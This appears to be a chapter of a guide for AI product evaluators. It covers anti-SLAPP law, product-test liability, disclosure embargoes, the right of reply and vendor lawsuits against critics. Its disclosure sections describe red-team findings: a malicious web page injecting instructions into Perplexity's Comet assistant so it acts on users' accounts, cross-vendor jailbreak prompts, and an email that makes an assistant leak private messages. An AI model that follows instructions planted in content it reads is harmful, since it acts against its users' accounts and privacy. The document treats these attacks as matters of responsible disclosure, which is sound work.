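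The EU's anti-SLAPP directive applies only to cases with cross-border implications. A case has these unless both sides are based in the same country as the court and everything else relevant is there too. If an American vendor sues a Berlin magazine in Berlin, the directive applies. If a German vendor sues the same magazine over a test in Germany, it probably doesn't, although the court might take account of elements abroad. The cross-border requirement excludes more than 90 per cent of cases, according to campaigners cited in Agence Europe's *No EU member state has met transposition deadline for anti-SLAPP directive*. That figure covers SLAPPs in general, and the share may well be lower for cases about AI products because so many of the vendors are foreign.

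The directive also requires a member state to refuse to enforce a judgment from outside the EU against one of its residents if the lawsuit was manifestly unfounded or abusive under that state's law. This is weaker protection than the SPEECH Act, which can block a judgment even if the company sued in good faith. But if an American vendor abusively sues a Berlin evaluator in London, the evaluator can also claim its losses from the vendor in a German court.

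Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the EU's anti-SLAPP directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (Van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists final laws in seven countries: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. Campaigners said that no country had fully implemented the directive and that only France and Malta had partly done so. The counts differ at least partly because a country can pass a law that doesn't do everything the directive requires. *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français* (Granchet, 2026) describes the French decree as a disappointment to defenders of free expression.

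On 15 July the European Commission began proceedings against 14 countries that had not reported complete laws implementing the EU's anti-SLAPP directive, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026). They included Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The directive binds 26 countries because Denmark has an opt-out, and 12 of them did not face proceedings at this stage.

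Some of the 14 countries have since acted. OBCT's *SLAPP, il Governo recepisce la direttiva contro le azioni legali temerarie* reports that Italy's government adopted a decree that critics say leaves nine cases in ten unprotected. Austria's bill goes further than the directive by covering purely domestic lawsuits. Media freedom groups welcomed this in a letter published by Komarova in *Austria* (2026). Parliament's justice committee approved the bill on 2 December, according to APA-OTS's *Paket gegen SLAPP-Klagen* (2026).

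### Germany's rule for product tests

German courts have a specific rule for product testers. In November 1969, Stiftung Warentest published a test of ski safety bindings, and a leading manufacturer sued to stop the magazine from distributing it. The company argued that the test lacked a sound scientific basis, departed from its original plan and compared an unrepresentative set of products.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in 1975. It held that a product test is normally lawful if the testers are neutral and competent and make a genuine effort to be accurate, and if their methods and conclusions are defensible. The result doesn't have to be correct. Within these limits, testers have considerable freedom in how they choose products, test them and present the results.

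Testers lose this protection if they deliberately misjudge a product, distort the results or choose products to favour one side. However, a company can't win damages just because the magazine was too kind to a competitor or left out an even worse product, according to *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest* by BDI, the federation of German industry. BDI told its members in 2011 that suing over such tests had virtually no chance of success if the testers had met the court's requirements.

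*Voraussetzungen eines zulässigen vergleichenden Warentests* (LG München I, 2023), a judgment of Munich's regional court, shows how much freedom testers have. Stiftung Warentest had rated a bicycle carrier "mangelhaft", its lowest grade, after it flew off its coupling in a simulated crash at 30 kilometres an hour, although the industry standard called for only 16. The manufacturer also complained that the test sled had no replica of a car's rear and that the deceleration reached 13 g, when the plan specified about 10.

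The court accepted the tougher test because crashes at 30 kilometres an hour are realistic in cities and every carrier had faced much the same conditions. The manufacturer had also seen the test plan beforehand without objecting, which the court counted against it. An AI evaluator could gain a similar advantage by sending vendors its marking rules, but not its questions, in advance.

German courts usually treat a test's grade and the reasons for it as opinion. But an evaluator can be liable for a false factual statement if readers would take it as important in its own right and the evaluator should have known it was false. Stiftung Warentest lost a case over a factual claim in 2014. It had given Ritter Sport's hazelnut chocolate its lowest grade because the label promised natural flavouring and the testers believed that one ingredient, piperonal, was synthetic. They had detected piperonal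 but only inferred how the supplier made it. Munich's courts barred the claim because readers would think the testers had proved it. An AI evaluator would run the same risk by stating as fact that a chatbot's answers got worse because the company switched to a cheaper model.

A more recent case may have reduced testers' freedom. In 2020 Stiftung Warentest gave a smoke detector made by Pyrexx a poor rating, which it later withdrew because the test conditions had put the product at a disadvantage. The appeal court in Frankfurt has held the foundation liable in principle, according to Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026). The decision leaves the 1975 rule in place, but good intentions may not protect a tester who uses unsuitable conditions. The rule doesn't protect vendors that test their competitors' products.

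### Australia's limit on lawsuits by companies

In Australia, a company can generally sue for defamation only if it is a nonprofit, or if it has fewer than ten employees and no ties to a larger company. OpenAI and Google therefore can't sue there, although a small start-up might be able to.

An executive whom the report accuses personally can still sue. A company of any size can also bring a claim for injurious falsehood, Australia's version of product disparagement, but must prove falsity, malice and actual loss. A firm that sells AI testing or competing products may also be sued under consumer law if its report is misleading. News organisations are largely exempt from that law when they report news.

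### Tesla's lawsuits in China

Tesla has been much more successful against critics in China than it was against the BBC. An Associated Press investigation found that over four years the company had sued at least six car owners, six bloggers and two media outlets there. Tesla won all 11 cases in which reporters could establish the verdict.

The best-known defendant is Zhang Yazhou, whose father was driving her Tesla when it crashed in February 2021. She blamed the brakes and two months later climbed onto a Tesla at the Shanghai motor show to protest. Tesla denied that the brakes had failed. A court later ordered her to apologise publicly and pay the company more than $23,000. She was appealing when the Associated Press reported on the case.

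China's Civil Code protects the reputation of companies as well as people. It gives news reporting some protection, but a publisher can lose it by distorting facts or failing to make reasonable checks. A chatbot user may find it hard to prove a fault because the vendor holds the records, much like a car owner who can't get the car's full data. Saving the full conversation and repeating the test would therefore be especially important in China.

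China's competition law also bars businesses from spreading false or misleading information that harms a competitor's reputation. Serious cases can be crimes. In 2018 police held Tan Qindong, a doctor in Guangzhou, for about three months after he wrote online that a popular medicinal liquor was "poison". An evaluator with staff in China therefore risks having them detained, as well as having to pay damages.

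### The same finding in London, Berlin and New York

Suppose a consumer group asks a well-known American company's chatbot 200 questions about refunds and reports that it got 66 wrong. The company says the true number is 40 and sues the group in its home city. The report concerns only the product and accuses nobody of dishonesty.

| | London | Berlin | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely claim | Malicious falsehood | False factual claim, or unlawful product test | Product disparagement |
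| Who proves whether the number is wrong | The vendor | Usually the vendor | The vendor |
| What else the vendor must prove | Malice, and actual or likely financial loss | For damages, fault and loss | Financial loss, and almost certainly actual malice |
| Early dismissal | Ordinary court rules | The directive's rules, once Germany has fully adopted them | New York's anti-SLAPP law |

If a group publishes a wrong score for a vendor's product because of an honest marking mistake, it should win in London and New York, because the vendor can't prove malice in London or actual malice in New York. In Berlin, the group may avoid damages if it tested carefully, but a court can still order it to stop repeating the wrong score, because such an order doesn't require fault. Correcting the score voluntarily would be cheaper than going to court. Switzerland also gives the vendor a statutory right of reply.

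Suppose the group adds the sentence "The company knows its chatbot misleads customers." In New York the vendor would still have to prove falsity and actual malice. In Berlin the burden of proof may shift to the group, because the sentence attacks the company's honour. In London the vendor could sue for defamation but would first have to show serious financial loss. The group would then have to prove what the company knew, which it can't do with its 200 test answers, or persuade the court that it reasonably believed publishing the accusation was in the public interest.

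## Giving the vendor notice before publication: embargoes and the right of reply

Evaluators contact vendors before publication for two reasons, which require very different amounts of time. An embargo keeps a finding from the public while the vendor fixes a flaw that others could exploit. A right of reply lets the vendor answer a claim, whether or not it fixes anything. For example, a consumer group that plans to accuse a company of knowingly misleading customers should put the accusation to the company first.

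Confusing an embargo with the right of reply can do harm. A newspaper that publishes details of a security hole after giving the vendor one day's notice may teach criminals how to attack people who have no protection yet. An evaluator who waits 90 days to publish a poor accuracy score leaves customers relying on a product the evaluator knows is unreliable.

### Security deadlines are getting shorter

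Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if the vendor has no patch. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret by not fixing it. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. If the vendor never answers, CERT/CC tries to warn companies that build on the affected product, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway.

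In 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, adopted a rule known as "90 plus 30". Vendors had 90 days to fix a flaw. If they met the deadline, the team waited up to another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the update.

In July 2025 Project Zero began publicly announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them. Willis (2025) explained that each announcement would name the vendor and the product and give the deadline, but leave out the technical details, which the team would publish much later. Phone makers, for example, often take a long time to pass on a fix from a chip company, and the team hoped that early notice would get phone makers to ask for the fix.

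AI has since made long embargoes harder to justify. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now find the same flaw sooner and can tell almost immediately from a patch what it fixes. Waiting 30 days after a patch therefore protects few people. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped this 30-day wait and announced that its 90-day limit would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

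Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change for flaws the company finds in other organisations' software. Anthropic says people are increasingly finding the same bugs independently. An evaluator who reports a security flaw in Claude could reasonably cite these deadlines, although Anthropic did not write them for its own products.

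Some security companies still allow much longer. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, gives vendors 120 days, but VulnCheck may share the details with its customers in the meantime so they can protect themselves.

| Who reports the flaw | Normal deadline | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 |
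| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | None |

Many vendors will struggle to meet the new deadlines. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 reports from 2026 that were closed by 3 November, nearly all because the vendor had fixed the flaw. Vendors had closed 36 of them within 60 days, but only 19 within 30. These counts understate the delays because they leave out flaws that were still open. Six reports were past their 90-day deadline, five of them about Google's own Android or Pixel products.

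Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadline could expose users to unfixed flaws. They also warned that companies might rush to fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more serious ones, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

Even announcing that a flaw exists has become riskier. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch because he knew roughly what the flaw involved. Project Zero's early notices give only a broad area, such as "Image Codecs" at Apple, but attackers can still use that to decide where to look. Silvanovich does not say in the announcement whether the notices will continue. An evaluator who has found an unfixed security flaw should avoid hinting at it on social media or in a conference programme.

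### A disclosure that worked and one that became a dispute

In 2025 Brave, which makes a web browser, found that a malicious web page could give instructions to the AI assistant in Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity. The assistant might then act on the user's other accounts. Brave published the dates of its exchange with Perplexity:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave found the flaw and reported it |
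| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave found the fix incomplete and sent more details |
| 11 August | Brave gave one week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's attack appeared to no longer work |
| 20 August | Brave published its report |

The process took 26 days. A company that runs an AI product on its own servers can often change it for everyone at once, so it needs less time than a phone maker whose users must each install an update. But after publication, Brave found that Perplexity still had not fully blocked this kind of attack. "Our attack no longer worked on 13 August" is safer than "Perplexity has fixed the flaw", because a small change to an attack may get past a new safeguard.

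Project Zero has found it hard to determine whether a flaw is fixed, even in ordinary software, and often exchanged several messages with a vendor about a single report. Under its new policy, the publication date no longer depends on whether the flaw is fixed. This suits AI products well, because a fix may stop an attack only some of the time.

Three months after Brave's report, the security company SquareX reported that a little-known function in Comet could let an attacker run programs on a user's computer. Perplexity publicly dismissed this as fake research, arguing that the attack would work only if a person turned on a developer setting and installed malicious software. SquareX stood by its findings and said that Perplexity had then quietly disabled the function.

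The update did not show who was right, because Perplexity might have removed an unnecessary risk while still believing the attack was far-fetched. Readers needed to know exactly what a victim would have to do for the attack to work, and how likely that was.

The companies also disagreed about the notice. SquareX said it had reported the problem two weeks before publication and received no answer, while Perplexity said it had received only a link to a document it could not open. An evaluator can avoid a dispute like this by putting the main facts in the message, attaching the evidence and asking the vendor to confirm that it can read both.

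### Flaws that several vendors share

A prompt that gets past one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Longpre and colleagues wrote with specialists in security, law and social science, addressed this problem. It argued that AI companies lagged far behind the software industry in handling outsiders' reports, and proposed three changes.

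Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, which would make findings easier to reproduce and sort. Companies would accept reports about many kinds of flaws besides security holes, and protect good-faith researchers with a safe harbour. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including other model developers and the companies that build products on their models.

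Notice is hardest to manage when several vendors' products share a flaw. Telling only one vendor leaves the others exposed, and that vendor's fix may reveal the flaw to attackers, but telling twenty makes a leak much more likely. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that existing disclosure systems have few precedents for many flaws specific to machine learning, and that coordination is particularly difficult when a flaw affects several AI systems. For a serious shared flaw, the most practical course today is to ask CERT/CC or a similar body to contact the vendors and set one disclosure date for all of them.

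Researchers can also limit what they publish. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) contacted the affected providers and released its methods, scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts. Only the providers and peer reviewers could see the full transcripts and the key showing which company provided each model. This made the attacks harder to copy, but customers could not learn whether they were using an affected product. There is much less reason to withhold the names once the providers have had time to act.

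The same researchers sent their findings through the providers' model feedback channels. A vendor's published response times for security reports may not apply to those channels, so the evaluator should set a date in the first message.

### When a failed accuracy or bias test needs an embargo

An embargo makes sense if publication would help someone cause harm and the vendor can realistically reduce that danger before the embargo ends. Most accuracy failures don't meet the first condition. If a report shows that a chatbot gets refund rules wrong, nobody can use that information to attack the chatbot's users, and users who learn of the problem can check its answers elsewhere.

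Delaying publication also leaves users at risk. If people ask a chatbot 100,000 questions about refunds each month and it gets 10 per cent wrong, then during a 90-day embargo it would give about 30,000 wrong answers to people who have had no warning.

A vendor can start fixing its product on the day it receives notice, and publication a week later doesn't stop that work. This is so even if, as the vendor might argue, a better product would help more people than a report that few customers will read. If the vendor promises a fix in three months, the evaluator can report that promise and test the product again then.

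Bias findings usually call for prompt publication too, because the people affected may need the information to defend their rights. In the United States, a job applicant normally has 180 or 300 days to file a federal discrimination complaint, depending on the state. A 90-day embargo on a biased hiring tool could use up half of the shorter period.

Some accuracy and bias tests uncover something others could exploit. For example, an evaluator might discover that adding a certain phrase to any job application moves it to the top of a hiring tool's list. Publishing the phrase would let some applicants cheat the rest. The evaluator can publish the evidence of bias at once and withhold the phrase until the vendor has had, say, 30 days to deal with it. The same approach works if a test accidentally reveals people's private data.

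If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, such as recommending a harmful dose of a common medicine, the evaluator should tell the vendor the same day and publish a warning as soon as it has checked the facts, rather than extend the embargo. Users can protect themselves from bad advice by ignoring it, but ignoring a hidden security flaw doesn't protect them.

### What journalists and product testers owe the vendor

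Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, has one of the clearest rules on replies. Under its code, a programme that alleges wrongdoing or incompetence should normally give those concerned "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond", and should say if they decline to comment. A broadcaster claiming that a company's chatbot endangers children would clearly need to offer the company that opportunity.

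The code that many British newspapers follow is looser. It requires them to give a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies when reasonably called for, and that opportunity may come after publication. Newspapers don't have to contact everyone they write about, but one that skips an obvious check may break the code's separate rule on accuracy. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to seek a response from people they accuse, but its code is voluntary.

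Courts have been reluctant to turn these customs into legal duties. In 1974 the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights refused to require newspapers to warn people before publishing stories about their private lives. But many European countries give people a legal right to reply after publication.

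Consumer testers usually give vendors more detail than journalists do. Stiftung Warentest sends manufacturers its measurements before publication but not the grades, so they can point out errors but can't yet dispute their ranking. Which? also prints vendors' replies, as it did in its chatbot test.

### What to send and how long to allow

The vendor needs to know exactly what the evaluator plans to claim. A request for "comment on a story about AI accuracy" gives it nothing specific to answer. A useful notice includes the product and version, the test dates, the main numbers and how the evaluator marked the answers. It also includes the full prompt and answer for each failure the report will quote, any accusation about the company's conduct, and a deadline with a time zone.

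The evaluator doesn't have to send the whole draft, unless it agreed to let the vendor review the draft in return for access. Sending the draft invites arguments about tone and gives the vendor time to prepare a campaign against the report. But the notice must not be milder than the published text. If the notice mentions "some inaccurate answers" and the headline uses the word "dangerous", the vendor has not had a chance to answer the published claim.

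No code sets a standard notice period. For a news story about one wrong answer, one or two working days are usually enough, because the vendor's staff can check it in an hour. For a test of several hundred answers, five working days is a fair minimum. The evaluator should allow more if the vendor has to look up old records, and avoid sending the notice just before a public holiday. A vendor that asks for more time should explain what it needs to check.

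Giving notice carries some risk. The vendor has no duty to keep the notice secret unless it agreed to, and it may publish its own account first or go to court. An evaluator should therefore finish the report and save all the evidence before sending the notice, so it can publish early if necessary.

### What to print

If the vendor's reply shows that an answer was marked wrongly, the evaluator should fix the score and check for similar mistakes. If the vendor gives a better figure from its own tests, the report should include it and say whether outsiders can check it. The report should give at most a few words to general assurances such as "We take accuracy seriously."

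The vendor's reply should appear near the claim it answers, because many readers never reach the end of an article. CERT/CC publishes vendors' statements even when they contradict its own assessment, which is a good rule for handling disagreements. If a vendor does not respond, the report should state when and how the evaluator contacted it, so that readers can tell whether it had a few hours or two weeks to reply.

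### If the vendor quietly changes the product

By holding some failures back, an evaluator can find out whether the vendor has corrected only the examples it received.

Suppose a chatbot got 66 of 200 questions wrong. The evaluator sends the vendor 16 of the failures, chosen at random, and keeps the other 50 private. After the reply deadline, the evaluator asks the chatbot all 66 questions again.

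| Result of the second test | Correct among the 16 sent | Correct among the 50 kept back | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 6 | The vendor corrected the examples |
| B | 13 | 40 | The vendor made a broader improvement |
| C | 2 | 6 | Little has changed, and the answers vary by chance |

Some failures will disappear by chance. Because the evaluator chose the 16 at random, this should happen at about the same rate in both groups, and a large difference between them needs another explanation. The evaluator should also repeat some questions that the chatbot answered correctly, in case an update has made those answers worse.

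The vendor can fairly object that it can't check the marking of answers it hasn't seen. Releasing the other 50 answers on publication, with a promise to correct any marking errors, largely meets this objection.

The report should give both scores with their dates, and the evaluator should ask the vendor whether it changed the product. A fair summary would be "The chatbot failed 66 questions on 4 January and 20 of them on 19 January." Omitting the first score would hide what customers experienced, and omitting the second would mislead people choosing a product now.

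### Palantir v. Republik

In December 2025 the Swiss online magazine *Republik* published two articles about Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis software to governments and businesses. The articles described Palantir's seven years of unsuccessful attempts to win Swiss federal customers and the risks of using its software. Palantir asked a court to make the magazine print 23 replies, known in Swiss law as counterstatements, but did not sue for defamation or damages.

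Swiss law gives a right of reply to any person or company directly affected by a factual statement in a regularly published medium. The company only has to offer a short factual answer and doesn't have to prove that the statement was false. The publisher can refuse the answer if it is obviously untrue, breaks the law or is off topic. The company must send its text within 20 days of learning of the statement and no later than three months after publication.

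The Handelsgericht des Kantons Zürich (2026), the commercial court that decided the case, said that a website counts as regularly published if its owner updates it with some regularity, even if it doesn't look like a magazine. A Swiss consumer group's website would almost certainly qualify, and a regularly updated ranking of chatbots might too. But the right of reply depends on where the publisher with editorial responsibility is based. An evaluator in London or New York doesn't face the Swiss rule just because people in Zurich read its report, although it can face a defamation claim where its readers are.

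On 4 June 2026 the court rejected 22 of the 23 requests, most of them for several reasons at once.

| Why requests failed | Example from the articles |
|---|---|
| The passage was an opinion | Calling Palantir's sales efforts "persistent" and its product "surveillance technology" |
| The passage was about somebody else | Describing how the US immigration agency hunts migrants |
| The article already contained Palantir's answer | Reporting its denial of direct involvement in Israeli targeting systems |
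| The reply did not contradict the claim | Palantir answered a passage about software informing decisions to kill by describing its use in maintenance and logistics |

Palantir also often failed to explain how a passage directly affected its reputation. The court would not accept a general complaint that an article made the company look bad.

The successful request concerned Foundry, one of Palantir's main products. *Republik* had written that Palantir originally developed it for American counter-insurgency operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. Palantir wanted to reply that it had built Foundry as a general product for commercial customers.

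*Republik* tried to show that this reply was obviously untrue by submitting a screenshot of a video that was no longer online and company material describing Palantir's code or lessons as "battle-tested". The court found that the evidence did not settle what Foundry was first built for, and that even serious doubts about a reply are not enough to block it. It disregarded further evidence because the magazine had submitted it too late without explaining why.

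*Republik* therefore had to publish a reply calling its statement false, although the court had not decided which version was true. The reply had to appear below the article in the same type size within five working days, and stay there as long as the article did, for at least 30 days. A publisher may add only whether it stands by its version and what sources it relied on.

The court divided the costs roughly in line with the result. Palantir had to pay 95 per cent of the 9,000 francs in court fees and contribute 9,900 francs to *Republik*'s legal expenses, a total of 18,450 francs. *Republik* had to pay the remaining 450 francs. Either side could appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

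Palantir welcomed the court's confirmation of its right to reply, according to Swissinfo's *Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine*, a republished Financial Times report. The International Press Institute's *Switzerland* praised the ruling for limiting the use of reply rights as "a weapon against public interest journalism". Before the ruling, Palantir had denied trying to intimidate the magazine and said it wanted only to correct significant inaccuracies, according to heise online's *Palantir vs. the "Republik"*. The court's decision shows that most of the requests were legally weak, but not why Palantir made them.

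The costs were trivial for a company with annual revenue of nearly $4.5 billion. *Republik*, which depends mainly on about 30,000 subscribers, had to answer 23 demands over several months. The case also brought it donations and far more attention for the articles, but a less well-known evaluator could not count on either.

In the dispute over targeting systems, the magazine had already printed Palantir's denial, and the court refused to make it print the same answer again. Someone testing AI products can therefore prevent a later demand for a reply by asking the vendor for one before publication.

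The Foundry decision is less reassuring for publishers. "The chatbot got 66 of 200 questions wrong" is a factual claim, so a vendor could ask a Swiss publisher to print "the correct number is 40". To refuse safely, the publisher would need the chatbot's saved answers and the marking rules to show that the reply is obviously untrue, and would have to give them to the court at the first opportunity.

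### Two schedules

Suppose an evaluator confirms that an AI email assistant reveals private messages when it reads a specially written email, and that a shopping chatbot gave wrong answers to 66 of 200 questions about refunds. The email flaw needs an embargo because any criminal could send such an email. The refund errors need only a right of reply.

| Date | Email assistant | Shopping chatbot |
|---|---|---|
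| 11 January | Send the vendor full details privately and name 10 February as the publication date | Send the claims, method and 16 random failures, and ask for a reply by 18 January |
| 18 January | Send a reminder if the vendor has not acknowledged the report | Receive the reply and check any corrections |
| 19 January | – | Repeat all the failed questions and some of the others |
| 21 January | – | Publish both results and the reply |
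| 26 January | Ask CERT/CC for help if the vendor is still silent | – |
| 3 February | Test the fix and send the planned claims for comment by 8 February | – |
| 10 February | Publish | – |

Thirty days is reasonable for the email assistant because the vendor runs it on its own servers and the flaw is serious. Asking for outside help after 15 days follows Anthropic's new practice. The evaluator should shorten the embargo to about a week if it learns that criminals are already using the flaw, which is also Anthropic's limit in such cases. If other vendors' assistants have the same flaw, CERT/CC should set a common publication date.

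The vendor might ask on 8 February for two more weeks. The evaluator could agree if a fix is already in testing and the vendor names a release date, but "we are still investigating" is a poor reason to extend the embargo. If there is no fix by 10 February, the evaluator can publish the product's name, describe the danger and tell users to turn the assistant off, while leaving out the email that triggers the leak.

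The shopping chatbot's vendor might also ask for more time. If it believes the evaluator marked 12 answers wrongly, a few extra days to check them would be worthwhile, since corrections could reduce the failures from 66 to 54. If the vendor wants to wait for a new model in March, the evaluator should publish on 21 January and mention the planned release.

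## Threats, lawsuits and corrections after publication

A vendor that objects to a published report usually starts by emailing to ask for a correction. If that fails, its lawyers may send a letter. It can also close the evaluator's account, ask websites to remove material, or sue. Many disputes end with the first email, but some vendors go straight to court.

| Vendor's step | What it can achieve | How the evaluator can respond |
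|---|---|---|
| Request for correction | A corrected report, or proof that the evaluator knew of the objection | Recheck the claim and answer in writing |
| Lawyer's letter | Sometimes a quick retreat, because even a reply costs money | Get a lawyer and tell the insurer before replying |
| Copyright takedown | Removal of posts, code or screenshots without a judge's approval | Send a counter-notice if the use was lawful |
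| Account suspension | An end to retesting | Appeal, and rely on the saved answers |
| Lawsuit | Damages, a court order or years of expense for the evaluator | Meet the court's deadlines and seek early dismissal |
| Demand for documents | Emails, drafts and the names of staff or sources | Negotiate the scope and claim any legal protection for sources |

A lawyer's letter has no legal force of its own, and it may be a bluff if it doesn't identify a false sentence. Under the court rules for media claims in England, a company should write to the publisher before it sues and quote the words it objects to, and the publisher should answer within 14 days if it can.

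An evaluator should take even a weak legal threat seriously. In the United States, anyone who can reasonably foresee a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise a party that deletes it. The evaluator should turn off automatic deletion and keep the original answers, marking sheets, drafts and messages. Staff should stop joking about the dispute in group chats, because the vendor's lawyers may read them. Defamation claims normally expire after a year in England, California and New York, but a vendor has four years to sue for breach of a written contract in California and six in New York, so the evaluator should keep the records after the defamation deadline has passed.

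Someone who didn't mark the original answers should then recheck the disputed claim. If the claim holds up, the reply can be short and include the evidence.

### Proctorio and the seven videos

Proctorio makes software that watches students through their webcams during exams and flags unusual behaviour. In August 2020 Ian Linkletter, a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia, criticised it on Twitter and posted links to seven of its instructional videos. The videos were unlisted on YouTube, so people needed the links to find them. Proctorio disabled the links, and Linkletter posted a screenshot showing that they no longer worked.

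On 1 September Proctorio sued him for breach of confidence and copyright infringement. It did not sue for defamation, so he couldn't win by proving his criticism true. The next day, without notifying him, it obtained a temporary injunction that barred him from downloading or sharing material from its online platform. He learned of the case when a newspaper reporter called, according to Vice's *An exam surveillance company is trying to silence critics with lawsuits*.

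Linkletter asked the court to dismiss the case under British Columbia's anti-SLAPP law. Linkletter (2021) told his supporters that while he waited for a hearing, Proctorio tried to extend the case to his private communications, but the court stopped it. In March 2022 Justice Warren Milman dismissed two smaller claims, over the screenshot and an alleged bypass of a technical lock, and let the rest continue. He found no concrete evidence so far that the tweets had done harm, according to The Ubyssey's *Linkletter considering appeal after anti-SLAPP application against Proctorio lawsuit mostly refused*. He also narrowed the injunction so that Linkletter could share anything he had obtained from a public source.

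The province's Court of Appeal upheld the ruling. In *Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated*, Fenlon (2023) explained that Proctorio only had to show grounds to believe that its case had a real prospect of success, and did not yet have to prove it. Much of the information in the videos was already public, but it was scattered, and the links were confidential. Linkletter had reached them by setting up a test course with no students and making himself the instructor. The court accepted that he had done Proctorio little harm, but it saw little public interest in protecting his use of the links because he could have made his criticisms without them.

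In January 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada (2024) refused to hear a further appeal and awarded costs against him. The two sides settled in November 2025, more than five years after the case began. Neither paid the other, and the injunction against posting Proctorio's help and instructional material became permanent.

Linkletter said he had spent his life savings "ten times over", according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Proctorio Settles Curious Lawsuit With Librarian Who Shared Public YouTube Videos*. About 900 donors and members of a university staff association gave tens of thousands of dollars more. A law firm represented him free of charge for the last year.

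Proctorio told The Ubyssey that the lawsuit was a narrow action, taken as a last resort because Linkletter had repeatedly distributed its confidential material. The courts found that Proctorio had an arguable case, but five years of litigation seems out of proportion to a handful of links that the company could disable itself. Linkletter thinks one purpose was to frighten other critics, and told Ars Technica that "a lot of people were scared to use the word Proctorio" (quoted in Downes, 2025). Nobody appears to have measured whether the lawsuit deterred critics.

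An evaluator with access to a vendor's training material should look for the same facts in public sources before publishing. Describing a confidential video instead of linking to it may still breach confidence. Linkletter said after the settlement that he could make every important point about Proctorio from public information.

### The student who fought a takedown

Erik Johnson, an engineering student at Miami University in Ohio, had to use Proctorio for two classes. He examined code that the software had saved on his own computer and argued on Twitter that it contradicted the company's claims. He linked to excerpts he had posted on the code-sharing sites Pastebin and GitHub, according to the complaint that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2021) later filed for him.

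Proctorio's chief executive, Mike Olsen, privately asked Johnson to remove the code. After Johnson refused, the company sent a copyright complaint, and Twitter removed three of his tweets, as Techdirt's *EFF, College Student Sue Proctorio Over DMCAs On Fair Use Critique Tweets* describes. TorrentFreak's *Student Sues Proctorio for Using DMCA Takedowns to Remove Critical Tweets* reports that the company also sent takedown requests to GitHub and Pastebin.

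Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that promptly removes material after a copyright complaint avoids liability for its users' infringement. Most sites therefore remove the material before checking whether the complaint is valid. The user can respond with a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and agreeing to the authority of a federal court. As EFF (2020) explained to Congress, the site can then restore the material after about two weeks unless the vendor sues first. By then, most of the period in which people read a news story may have passed. An evaluator can publish the report on its own site and store screenshots separately, so that a complaint about one image doesn't take down the whole report.

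Twitter restored Johnson's tweets. EFF credits the counter-notice, while Daily Dot reported that Twitter had found Proctorio's complaint incomplete. In April 2021 EFF sued Proctorio on Johnson's behalf, arguing that he had made fair use of the code and that the company had sent its complaints in bad faith. Proctorio countersued for copyright infringement and for damage to its reputation and business. According to Daily Dot, it also demanded all communications about exam software from Fight for the Future, a campaign group that was not a party to the case.

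About a year later both sides dropped their claims, and the tweets stayed up. No court decided whether Johnson's excerpts were fair use, but he had a good argument that they were, because quoting short pieces of code to support a criticism is much like quoting a book in a review.

Johnson's case went better than Linkletter's for at least two reasons. He took short excerpts from files on his own computer, whereas Linkletter shared whole videos from an area meant for instructors. Johnson also had free legal representation from the start of his lawsuit. The cases were in different countries, so it is hard to know how much each difference mattered.

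### CrowdStrike v. NSS Labs

CrowdStrike had better grounds for complaint. In 2016 it paid NSS Labs, a company that tested security products and sold the results, to test its Falcon software privately. CrowdStrike disliked NSS's methods and declined to join a public comparison. NSS tested Falcon anyway, using access it had obtained through a reseller, and CrowdStrike cut off that access when it found out.

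In February 2017, days before NSS planned to release the results at a security conference, CrowdStrike sued in federal court in Delaware. It accused NSS of breaching their contract and misusing trade secrets, and asked for an emergency order blocking publication. The judge refused on 13 February because CrowdStrike had not shown the irreparable harm such an order requires. NSS published the next day and gave Falcon a "Caution" rating, while acknowledging that the test was incomplete.

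The lawsuit continued for two more years. In 2018, NSS sued CrowdStrike and other security companies, accusing them of conspiring to restrict independent tests. CrowdStrike and NSS settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. NSS retracted its published results, admitting that they were inaccurate and that it had not properly configured Falcon's prevention features.

A retraction in a settlement is weaker evidence than an independent retest, since NSS had a reason to give CrowdStrike what it wanted. But NSS's admission about the settings was specific and supported what CrowdStrike had argued since 2017. Buyers had had the rating for two years before NSS retracted it.

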